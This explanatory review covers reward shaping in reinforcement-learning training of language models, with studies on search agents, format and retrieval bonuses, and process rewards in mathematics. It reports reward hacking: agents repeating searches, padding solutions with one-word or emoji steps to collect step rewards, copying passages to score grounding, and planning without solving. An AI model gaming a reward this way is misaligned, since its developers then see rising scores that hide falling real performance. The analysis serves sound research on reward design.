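Training on the proxy moves the point roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is below 90 degrees. When the point hits a face, it can only slide along that face in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

In a simplified two-dimensional example, x measures how much a search agent uses helpful searches and y how much it uses redundant ones, both from 0 to 1. Redundant searches hurt performance, so the true reward is x − 0.5y, but the proxy, x + y, rewards them. Training starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.2 and raises both at the same rate until x reaches 1 and y reaches 0.7, which increases the true reward from 0.40 to 0.65. After that, only y can increase. As it rises to 1, the proxy climbs from 1.7 to 2 while the true reward drops to 0.50.

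Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in small artificial tasks, including grid mazes and randomly generated decision processes. They drew pairs of rewards at random, blended each pair into ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, and optimised each proxy with increasing force. The true reward rose and then fell in only 19.3% of the experiments, though a rate for random rewards doesn't carry over to hand-made bonuses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar rise and fall for language models trained on learned reward models.

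A designer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ can also use this geometry to decide when to stop training. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the search example, θ is about 72 degrees, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first and 1 along the face, so training stops exactly at the peak.

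In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the task. It is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even though the true reward might have kept rising. For a language model, a designer would also have to estimate the distances from rollouts and find a believable bound on θ.

These experiments optimised the proxy by itself, while shaping adds it to the outcome reward. A small weight keeps the sum close to the outcome reward, which should make a drop less likely. In GRPO, a small weight doesn't give this protection when every answer in a group is wrong, because the outcome reward is then constant and normalisation cancels the weight.

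Strong optimisation can also bring out behaviour that the starting policy almost never shows. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the effect of training on a proxy r with a KL penalty of strength β. At the optimum, the true reward r* changes by

$$\Delta = \text{Cov}_{\text{base}}\!\left(r^*,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{r/\beta}]}\right)$$

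where the covariance and the expectation are over outputs of the starting model. The ordinary correlation between r and r* does not decide the result. As β shrinks, the exponential puts more and more of the weight on the outputs with the highest proxy scores, however rare they are.

Suppose half of an agent's rollouts run no search and are right 20% of the time, and 49% run one search and are right 60% of the time. The remaining 1% repeat a query until they run out of turns and are never right. Overall, the agent is right 39% of the time. The proxy scores the three kinds of rollout 0, 1 and 2, and it correlates with success. Optimising the proxy with β = 1 raises accuracy to 47%. With β = 0.2, 75% of rollouts repeat a query until they run out of turns, and accuracy falls to 15%.

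At first, accuracy rises with the proxy during training, then it levels off or declines while the proxy keeps rising. The correlation between the proxy and correctness, measured on fresh rollouts from each stage, weakens and may turn negative.

### Early habits can reduce exploration

A policy can also settle on a rewarded behavior before it has learned a better one. In *FrameThinker*, a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward led the model, early in training, to stop inspecting the video. Every action risked a format error and a score of zero, and guessing in the correct format avoided that risk.

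Suppose the format and accuracy rewards are each 1. A direct guess always has the correct format and is right 25% of the time, while an attempt that inspects the video has the correct format half the time and is then right 60% of the time. The average reward is 1.25 for guessing and 0.8 for inspecting. Without the format reward, inspecting has the higher average, 0.3 compared with 0.25. Once the model stops inspecting, it no longer gets the practice that would have reduced its format errors. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) describes a related problem in mathematics, where strict format rules penalise correct solutions by models that cannot yet follow the rules.

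Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a policy can stay in this kind of trap for an arbitrarily long time. A language model gives each output a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In the simplest case they analyse, training raises an output's logit at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the logit of a common output with a decent reward can rise faster than that of a rare output with the best reward.

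Suppose the best output gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, with starting probabilities of 1%, 30% and 69%. The average reward is −0.44, which gives the best output an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. But the mediocre output's logit grows about 26 times as fast because the policy produces it 30 times as often. Once the policy produces the mediocre output almost every time, the average reward is close to 0.8, so the best output's advantage is only about 0.2, and the policy rarely samples it.

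The effect of this attraction depends on how similar the mediocre output is to the best one. Learning the mediocre output need not be a problem if it also makes the best one more likely, but if it makes the best one less likely, the policy may never learn to produce it. For example, a format habit is harmless in this respect when correct solutions use the same format, but harmful when it replaces the searching or reasoning that leads to them.

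Typically, the rewarded behaviour rises steeply early on, alternatives such as tool calls decline, and accuracy settles at a low level. Low entropy is a common but unreliable sign of this collapse, since entropy in Wang's runs rose again afterwards while success did not recover. Removing the bonus may not help if it is done too late. Wang's agent had a success rate of 40.1% when the bonus was faded out before the decline began, but a slower fade did not stop the decline.

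### Some wrong rewards are harmless or even useful

According to the same analysis by Shang and colleagues, a mismatch between a proxy and the true reward is not always harmful. Its effect depends on which outputs become more likely during training, and therefore on the starting policy.

| Reward error | Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A poor output scores higher than the best one | None | Harmful, since training can end in reward hacking |
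| A poor output gets a middling score | The score is above the policy's starting average, and the output starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful, since training can stall on it |
| An output gets a wrong but low score | The score is below the starting average, and the output is not one of the best | Harmless, since it generally gains no probability |
| An output gets any wrong score | The starting policy almost never produces it | Harmless within a limited amount of training |
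| A mediocre output gets a low score | It starts out more likely than the best one | Helpful, since training can head directly for the best one |

These conditions imply that the same format bonus can hinder a weak model and barely affect a strong one. Suppose 30% of outputs are well formatted, independently of correctness, and the bonus is 0.1. A model that is right 1% of the time has an average reward of 0.04, so a well-formatted wrong answer is above average and tends to gain probability. For a model that is right half the time, the average is 0.53, and the same answer is far below it. GRPO would still reinforce the second model's well-formatted wrong answers in groups where every answer is wrong, but only 6% of its groups of four would be like this.

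The allowance for rare outputs is narrow, because the starting probability that counts as negligible in the proof shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the earlier example, repeated queries began at 1% of rollouts and still came to dominate under strong optimisation.

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Each prompt came with two constraints on the response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint the response satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier for the untrained model, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work when the constraints were about equally easy.

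Starting probabilities did not always determine the outcome. With some uneven pairs, partial credit taught both constraints quickly, even where the all-or-nothing reward failed. The proofs assume a single prompt, a simplified model and exact updates instead of sampled ones. The advice to reward only full success applies only if the starting policy sometimes achieves it. For policies that almost never do, Shang and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on partial credit first and then switching to the strict reward did better than using the strict reward throughout.

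## What happens when search agents are rewarded for intermediate steps?

Search agents are useful for testing shaping rewards because a program can check most of their steps, such as whether a query has the right tags, whether the retrieved passages contain the reference answer, and whether the model finished its answer. Several teams have trained the same model with and without a reward for one of these steps. Rewards for correct format and for finishing an answer often raised accuracy, while rewards for retrieval did not.

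### Correct format

Jin and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on two question-answering datasets. Each size came in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and an instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to follow requests. They trained every model with both PPO and GRPO, once with exact match as the only reward and once with a format reward added, then measured exact match on seven test sets.

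The weight λ sets how much the format counts:

| Answer | Format | Reward | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Broken | 1 − λ | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Correct | λ | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The format check covers the whole rollout. Tags must be paired and in the right order, with no text between pairs, and the rollout must end with an answer. A rollout with one sentence outside the tags fails, even if every search ran.

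The next table gives the average exact match without the format reward, followed by the average with it.

| Model | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 0.303 → 0.389 | 0.312 → 0.382 |
| 3B instruction-tuned | 0.325 → 0.334 | 0.336 → 0.319 |
| 7B base | 0.431 → 0.434 | 0.350 → 0.420 |
| 7B instruction-tuned | 0.385 → 0.370 | 0.396 → 0.378 |
| 14B base | 0.479 → 0.459 | 0.462 → 0.491 |
| 14B instruction-tuned | 0.433 → 0.456 | 0.446 → 0.471 |

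The base models gained 4.0 percentage points on average, and the instruction-tuned models gained 0.1. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to the base models' weakness at following instructions, which keeps them from calling the search engine reliably. The 3B base model trained with PPO gained the most, improving by 2.0 to 2.4 points on the three test sets of simpler questions and by 8.7 to 23.5 points on the four that require several linked facts. This fits their explanation, because an agent that often writes its tags incorrectly has more chances to fail when it has to search twice.

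Accuracy fell with format rewards in four of the twelve pairs, including one with a base model, although the paper's abstract calls these rewards "effective in improving final performance" and its results section says they improve it "consistently". The conclusion fits these results better because it limits the benefit to certain scenarios. Some of the drops may be noise. The 7B instruction-tuned model lost 1.5 points under PPO, almost entirely because its score on one test set fell from 0.414 to 0.317.

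The comparison also slightly favours the format reward, because Jin and colleagues tried weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and kept the best one for each model size, while exact match alone had no weight to tune. In their sweep on the 7B base model, a small weight did little and a very large one lowered accuracy. In the reward table, a wrong answer in perfect tags earns more than a correct answer in broken ones once the weight exceeds 0.5, which may explain the drop. Larger weights also made the training reward converge faster, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because at λ = 0.8 an agent that always uses its tags correctly still earns 0.8 per rollout even if every answer is wrong.

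A format reward was not enough for every model that struggled to search. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It scored only 0.344 with PPO and 0.100 with GRPO, compared with 0.434 and 0.420 for the ordinary base model. The reasoning model rarely called the search engine early in training. The format reward did not specifically encourage searching, because the format check accepts a rollout that reasons and answers without it.

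*DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found that a format reward helped on much harder questions, modelled on ones that take people hours of browsing to answer, but it uses the term "format reward" differently. A rollout earns 1 if every step is well formatted and a judging model accepts the final answer, and 0 otherwise. Format is therefore a condition for the outcome reward and earns nothing by itself.

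The agent answered the same 266 test questions after every 40 updates. Accuracy stayed near 8% without the condition, but rose steadily with it and remained about 2 points higher throughout. That gap is only about five questions, and a single score near 10% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The gap persisted across tests, which makes chance less likely, but the tests weren't independent because they reused the same questions on successive versions of the same models.

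### Retrieval

Jin and colleagues first chose a format weight, then added a retrieval bonus, which rewards a well-formatted wrong answer if the retrieved text contains the reference answer word for word.

| Model | Algorithm | Format reward only | Format and retrieval rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
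| 7B base | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The abstract describes the impact of retrieval rewards as "limited". That is fair for GRPO, but under PPO the 3B model lost 4.9 points, more than half of what it had gained from the format reward. Its score fell on all seven test sets, so the loss wasn't due to one unlucky test set. These results used a retrieval weight of 0.1, and accuracy fell further at the other two weights tested, 0.3 and 0.5. With a retrieval weight of 0.5 and a format weight of 0.4, a wrong answer after a successful search would earn 0.9, so a correct answer would add only 0.1.

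The test for a successful search is also crude. If the question asks where a film's director was born, a search that correctly identifies the director earns no bonus unless the passages also name the birthplace. But a search that returns an irrelevant passage can earn the bonus if the answer is short, such as a year, and appears there by chance. Jin and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have steered agents away from search habits they would have learned from the outcome reward.

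Their experiments with different search engines support the idea that agents can learn when to search without a retrieval bonus. An agent that received random passages soon stopped searching. One with a weak, keyword-based engine searched more and more often, and one with a stronger engine made a moderate number of searches. Better passages also improved accuracy. When the strongest engine replaced the keyword engine, the share of answers found in the passages rose from 17.6% to 30.4%, and exact match rose from 0.352 to 0.430.

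Jin and colleagues compared the retrieval rewards by accuracy alone, so their results don't show whether the bonus improved retrieval. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ATTRICITE*, measured both accuracy and retrieval. Their agent, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, reads a passage from a scientific paper with one citation removed. It can take up to five actions to search an index of papers, inspect the results and select the missing source, called the target. The outcome reward is 1 for selecting the target and 0 for any other paper. The shaped version adds 0.1 if the target appears in any search result.

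The agent can only select a paper it has found, so a rollout receives 1.1 for selecting the target, 0.1 for finding it but selecting something else, and 0 for never finding it. Accuracy is the share of rollouts that find the target multiplied by the share of those that select it.

| Training examples | Reward | Accuracy | Found the target | Selected it once found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Untrained model | 49.39% | 58.64% | 84.22% |
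| 350 | Outcome and retrieval | 51.95% | 62.54% | 83.07% |
| 350 | Outcome only | 59.75% | 68.12% | 87.73% |
| 1,000 | Outcome and retrieval | 58.31% | 67.22% | 86.73% |
| 1,000 | Outcome only | 58.97% | 68.67% | 85.88% |

With 350 examples, the agent that earned a bonus for finding the target found it less often than the agent given only the outcome reward. Retrieval and accuracy both rose slightly in the shaped run, but accuracy rose four times as much with the outcome reward alone, which someone watching only the shaped run would have missed. With 1,000 examples, the two rewards did about equally well.

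One possible reason is that the bonus added little information. The untrained model already selected the target in 84% of the rollouts that found it, so only about 9% of all rollouts found the target and then chose another paper. The bonus separates those rollouts from the other failures. If all eight rollouts in a group select the wrong paper but one has found the target, that one gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so the update also reinforces its wrong choice. This would fit the slight drop in selection accuracy, from 84.2% to 83.1%, but Choi and colleagues did not test the explanation.

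With 350 examples, the accuracy gap was 7.8 points (95% interval 3.5 to 12.2) and remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The separate differences in finding and selecting the target did not remain significant after the correction. With 1,000 examples, the accuracy gap was 0.7 points (interval −2.1 to 3.6).

Choi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory and warn against drawing general conclusions about reward shaping from it. They designed it after settling on their main set-up and tried only one bonus size. The runs on the two training sets also used different memory settings and testing schedules, so the extra data may not be why shaping gave a better result with 1,000 examples than with the smaller set.

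Each figure averages three test runs of a single trained model, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs. The team also chose which saved version of each 350-example model to test by its score on just 60 validation questions. That score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the team could have picked a mediocre version of either model because it scored well by luck.

### Several behaviours at once

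Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent whose accuracy fell while its reward rose. The reward had five parts:

$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

The reward had five parts, which all counted whether or not the answer was correct. F1 measured word overlap, and grounding measured how much of the answer appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three parts penalised the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

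Average exact match on held-out questions was about 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000 it had dropped to 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as responses outgrew the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma dates the split between reward and accuracy to step 1,302, but it appears in the logged figures by step 1,000.

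Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot and produce answers that merely looked well supported, but the log shows about one query per question at step 1,000, with grounding at about 88%. Those figures are consistent with an agent that searches once and copies a phrase from the passages, which avoids the penalties for cost and repetition and still scores well on grounding. This would do the most damage on questions that need a second search.

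This report comes from one practitioner, who doesn't mention repeating the collapsed run with another random seed. Early evaluations in the project used about 36 questions per dataset, so an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. Averaging over several datasets reduces this noise, but chance could still explain part of the 7-point drop if the two averages came from those evaluations.

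Removing the extra terms did not solve the problem either. At about step 600, Verma stopped a run with F1 as the only reward, after the agent had collapsed into needless searching. A later version kept the extra terms but scaled them by how correct the answer was.

A single penalty gave better results in *DeepDive*. Lu and colleagues averaged the word overlap between every pair of queries in a rollout and subtracted 0.1 times that average from the reward. The penalty therefore ranged from 0, when no queries shared any words, to 0.1, when every query was the same. Late in training, it raised accuracy by about 20% and cut tool calls by about 14%. The finished agent scores 12.0% on this set of questions, so the 20% is presumably a relative gain, again worth about 2 points.

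This penalty applies to both correct and incorrect rollouts, so an agent could raise its reward by writing varied but useless queries. Accuracy still rose, so the agent cannot have been writing mostly useless queries. However, Lu and colleagues report that the trained agent tends to search too much, which they attribute mainly to training with difficult questions.

### Partial credit and unfinished answers

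Partial credit for the final answer can also teach an agent to complete the steps that lead to one. Jayadas and colleagues compared three rewards: exact match, word overlap, and word overlap with a floor of 0.1 for well-formed answers. They trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each reward, using a different random seed each time. They then compared the models on held-out questions after at most 180 updates, the most that all nine runs completed.

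| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Word overlap | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Word overlap with floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

The exact-match reward gave the lowest exact-match score with all three seeds. If the three rewards were equally effective, the probability that one chosen in advance would come last every time is about 0.037. The probability that any of the three would do so is 0.11, so the evidence is suggestive rather than strong. Jayadas and colleagues also picked the best saved version of each model using the same questions they report scores on, which inflates every score.

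Partial credit may mainly have sped up learning. When the seed-44 runs continued to about 310 updates, the exact-match model rose from 0.249 to 0.318, passing the model trained with the floor, at 0.309. The model trained on word overlap without the floor was still ahead, at 0.352.

The exact-match models did worse on multi-step questions mostly because they more often failed to reach an answer. This happened in 22.8% of their rollouts, compared with 12.7% for the models trained with word overlap and 5.0% for those trained with word overlap and the floor. All three did best when they finished after two searches, and in those rollouts the exact-match models were right slightly more often than the others. Partial credit gives the agent a reason to finish because many wrong answers share a word with the reference and earn something, whereas under exact match a wrong answer earns 0, the same as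 an unfinished rollout.

The floor made almost no difference to accuracy and did no visible harm. Compared with word overlap alone, it changed exact match by +0.9, +0.9 and −1.0 points across the three seeds. With seed 42, accuracy moved by less than a point, even though the floor raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2% and the share of answer words found in the retrieved passages from 83.0% to 88.5%.

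Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, found the opposite for partial credit. They trained Qwen2.5 models with PPO on each of three rewards: exact match, word overlap, and word overlap minus 0.1 for never searching and 0.1 for giving no answer.

| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, word overlap | 3B, exact match | 3B, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
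| Word overlap | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Word overlap with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Agents trained on word overlap alone scored lower on word overlap than agents trained on exact match, because they stopped answering. Their overall score fell along with the share of questions they answered, while their accuracy on those questions stayed about the same. Agents trained with the penalties kept answering and finished ahead of those trained on exact match.

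Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to missing and wrong answers both earning zero, so the agent loses nothing by not answering. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the exact-match runs in this comparison did not collapse, even though exact match also gives zero to missing answers and gives zero to more of the wrong ones.

The penalties work much like the floor that Jayadas and colleagues used, since both make a completed wrong answer worth more than a missing one. The penalties helped agents that had stopped answering, but the floor did little for a model that mostly kept answering without it. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on a 7B model in which word overlap beat exact match. They conclude that neither model size nor the lack of a floor predicts the collapse, and that its trigger is still unknown.

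Rewarding exact match can also lead to collapse. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues used this reward with a prompt that required written reasoning before each action. The agent began to produce more and more reasoning tags, and its performance collapsed. In the ten steps before the collapse, the number of tags correlated with the reward at 0.43, compared with about −0.05 in a stable run. A collapse in a run with shaping rewards is therefore weak evidence against them unless a matching run without them stays stable.

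### When did the extra reward help?

The extra rewards helped most when agents often failed at a necessary step and the outcome reward gave them little chance to learn it. At the start of training, Jayadas and colleagues' model matched the reference answer on fewer than 5% of training questions. With groups of five independent attempts, at least 78% of groups would contain no exact match, but partial credit could still rank the attempts in them.

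The untrained model in *ATTRICITE* was right 49% of the time, and each group contained eight attempts at the same question. If all questions were equally hard, only about 0.4% of groups would have no correct answer. Questions vary in difficulty, so the true share must be higher, but the outcome reward still gave the model plenty of successes to learn from.

That comparison also suggests that a step can be a bottleneck without needing its own reward. Even Choi and colleagues' best agent failed to find the target in about 32% of its attempts, and better retrieval accounted for most of its improvement. But every correct selection required a successful search, so the outcome reward already encouraged retrieval. When a base model misformats its tags or an agent has stopped answering, correct answers may be too rare for the outcome reward to correct these problems.

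Wrong answers could earn the extra reward both in cases where it helped and in cases where it didn't. The format reward of Jin and colleagues gave wrong answers up to 0.4 and still helped most base models. The retrieval bonus in *ATTRICITE* gave them only 0.1 and did not help. Rewarding wrong answers may matter more in longer runs or with several bonuses, as in Verma's report, but none of these studies varied this factor while holding everything else fixed.

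The missing-skills explanation also has exceptions. Among the 14B models, both instruction-tuned versions gained from the format reward, while the base version lost 2 points under PPO. If weak instruction-following were the only factor, the pattern should have been the reverse. Base and instruction-tuned models also differ in ways other than their ability to write tags.

In these comparisons, only Jayadas and colleagues report repeating the training with different seeds. Xu and colleagues' reproduction of Search-R1 gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the others. Their 7B model reached 0.403, while Jin and colleagues report 0.431 for what appears to be the same set-up. That 2.8-point gap is larger than eight of the twelve changes that followed the addition of a format reward, but well below the gains of 7.0 to 8.6 points for the 3B base model, and for the 7B base model under GRPO.

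## What happens in mathematics and code when steps, format, length or partial results are rewarded?

A step of mathematical reasoning is harder to check than a search query, so designers usually score it with a process reward model, which makes mistakes. Format, length and the number of passed tests are easy to measure, but rewarding them can also fail, especially when a wrong answer can earn the reward.

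### Adding up step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, built a process reward model without human labels. For each step of a sample solution, another language model tried eight times to finish the solution from that point. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A pointless remark after sound reasoning can therefore count as a correct step, because the model can still reach the answer from there.

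They then used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 5, and each step earned its score, up to 1. In one solution from the trained model, five short steps such as "Establish formula" scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Further steps were a single word or an emoji, and three of these scored 0.20, 0.12 and 0.13. Because even these low scores were positive, every extra step raised the return, which reached 146. At an average of 0.15, 34 such steps earn more than a correct answer.

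The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems. For greedy answers, the model picks the most likely token at each step. An epoch is one pass through the training questions, and runs with no epoch stated lasted five epochs.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correctness only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Plus a learned score for the whole solution | 30.57 | 27.12 |
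| Plus step scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus standardised step scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Plus standardised step scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Plus clipped step scores | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus differences between step scores | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus clipped differences | 31.44 | 28.20 |

With plain step scores, the model did worse than before training. Standardising the scores only delayed the collapse. The learned score for the whole solution made almost no difference, probably because the correctness reward already provided the same information more accurately.

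Gao and colleagues tested two possible remedies, a penalty for each step and averaging the reward over length, on correct solutions that they had artificially padded. Under both, some padded solutions still received higher rewards than the originals.

### Clipping, differences and minimums

The first fix, Clip, replaces a step's score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding can't raise the total. The second, Delta, gives the last step no reward and treats its score as zero. Every earlier step gets its own score minus the next step's score, so the rewards add up to the first step's score, however many steps follow. The policy-invariance theorem for potential-based shaping does not apply to Delta, despite the similar form, because the model writes the first step and can influence its score.

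Together, the two fixes removed a loss of more than 19 points in greedy accuracy and raised it 0.86 points above the result from rewarding correctness alone. That gain is about 43 of MATH's 5,000 test problems, too few to rule out chance with a single training run. Repeating the comparison on six models gave better evidence. The combined fix beat rewarding correctness alone on every measure except one model's greedy accuracy.

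In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained their process reward model on human labels, and it gave wrong steps negative scores. Adding up the scores still ruined training almost immediately. The next table follows one of their solutions, in which steps 1 to 3 plan the work and steps 4 to 9 carry it out.

| Step | Score | Sum from this step on | Minimum form | Smoothed minimum form |
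|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Although the solution as a whole is wrong, the sum gives positive credit to the planning steps and negative credit to all the working. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything.

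Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step of n, the return from step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w\end{cases}$$

In practice they multiply each score by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), which approaches this rule as the temperature T shrinks. With T = 1, as in the last column, every step loses probability, and the first wrong step loses the most.

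Adding a step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a bad score. Cheng and colleagues list solutions with one step or none among the remaining failures.

With the minimum form, step scores alone matched the performance of correctness rewards in 30% as many training steps, across three base models. The best model, which also used 10% verifiable rewards, averaged 53.3% on five benchmarks. In these experiments, training with correctness rewards could also collapse within five updates when the answer checker accepted long, repetitive solutions.

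The same process reward model did help in choosing between finished solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 solutions gave 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for a majority vote. This fits a wider pattern described in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which step scores often beat whole-solution scores for selection but have a less clear advantage in reinforcement learning. Unlike selection, training changes the solutions themselves, in whatever direction raises the score.

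Accuracy can fall even when the total step reward is bounded, as it did when Singh and colleagues gave a high weight to step credits that summed to zero within each solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* instead deducts 0.3 when a wrong solution repeats its early steps. A repetitive wrong solution with a process score of 0.5 still earns 0.2, more than a wrong solution that scores 0 without repeating steps.

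Step rewards can also help at first and later hurt. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent earned process rewards for steps such as inspecting footage and reflecting. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the agent continued to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. On one editing task, training that phased out the process reward improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for training on the outcome reward alone.

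### Scoring quality and counting steps

A judge can also score the whole response once, so there are no step scores to add up. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in *Trinity-RFT*, which describes a training framework. A 32-billion-parameter model rated each response between −0.5 and 0.5, and the framework added the rating to the ordinary reward. If that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the highest-rated wrong answer can at most tie with the lowest-rated correct one.

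Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, rose above that of the run without ratings, and the ratings improved during training. In a second experiment, a bonus for responses that differed from the rest of their group also raised accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the design is weak because the runs lasted 36 steps and Pan and colleagues present the accuracies as curves without repeated seeds.

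The quality experiment also has a confound, because the judge is about twenty times the size of the policy. A judge that large can often identify correct reasoning, so its ratings add information that the outcome reward lacks. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy may have picked up some of the judge's tendencies, since its responses grew slightly longer. A judge no stronger than the policy might not produce a similar gain.

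Counting reasoning steps is easier than judging them. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used an automatic search to find good reward functions. One of the top five gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. The model trained with it had an F1 score of 0.787 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

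The paper checked that model for padding. The model's reasoning averaged 6.1 lines, about twice the required number. Correct responses were longer than wrong ones (6.5 lines vs. 5.5), and more of their lines contained arithmetic (63% vs. 51%). This makes simple padding unlikely, but comparing right and wrong answers from one model can't show that the bonus improved accuracy. A fourth line adds no reward, which limits the possible damage. At least 90% of the responses reached the three-line threshold, so by the end of training the bonus rarely distinguished one response from another.

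In the bachelor's thesis *Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta ran a less favourable test of three reward designs, with five training runs for each. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions. All three designs gave no reward to a response in the wrong format.

| Terms in the reward | Accuracy on GSM8K | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, format | 48.4% | 287 |
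| Correctness, format, length, variety of wording | 22.8% | 412 |
| The same, plus step markers such as "Step 1" or "Next" | 29.9% | 385 |

Step markers appeared in 64.9% of responses without any reward for them. Rewarding them raised that to nearly 100%, but accuracy was far below that of the simplest design. The markers may not explain the lower accuracy, because it was even lower with the length and wording terms alone. Several weights changed between designs, so the thesis's results don't isolate the effect of any one term.

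The paper also reports that responses with step markers were right about half the time in every design. That can't be true of the third design, where nearly every response had markers and only 29.9% of all responses were right.

### Format without correctness

The clearest collapse under a format reward comes from an experiment with no reward for correct answers. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K questions, with eight attempts at each, under three different rewards. The table shows format compliance and accuracy before training and after 100 steps.

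| Reward | Format compliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correctness only | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 0.7 × correctness + 0.3 × format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

Most of the loss in accuracy in the first run occurred by step 20, when accuracy was down to 0.060 and format compliance was already 0.968. After that, the format reward was nearly saturated, so most groups would have produced no update.

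A format-only reward is an extreme case because it gives a careful solution and an empty pair of tags the same score. The model can therefore stop solving the problem without losing reward, and a response with less working has fewer places to break the format. In the second run, format compliance almost disappeared instead, because the check accepted the right number anywhere in the response.

When the reward included both terms, both measures improved, and accuracy ended within a point of the correctness-only run. Designers normally use a mixture like this, so the fall to 0.025 is weak evidence about the effect of ordinary format bonuses. It does show which way the update goes in groups where every answer is wrong and only the format differs.

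The experiment used one seed per reward and 50 evaluation questions, too few to compare the second and third runs. The collapse in the first run is much too large to be sampling error in the evaluation, though it might be milder with a different seed.

### Length

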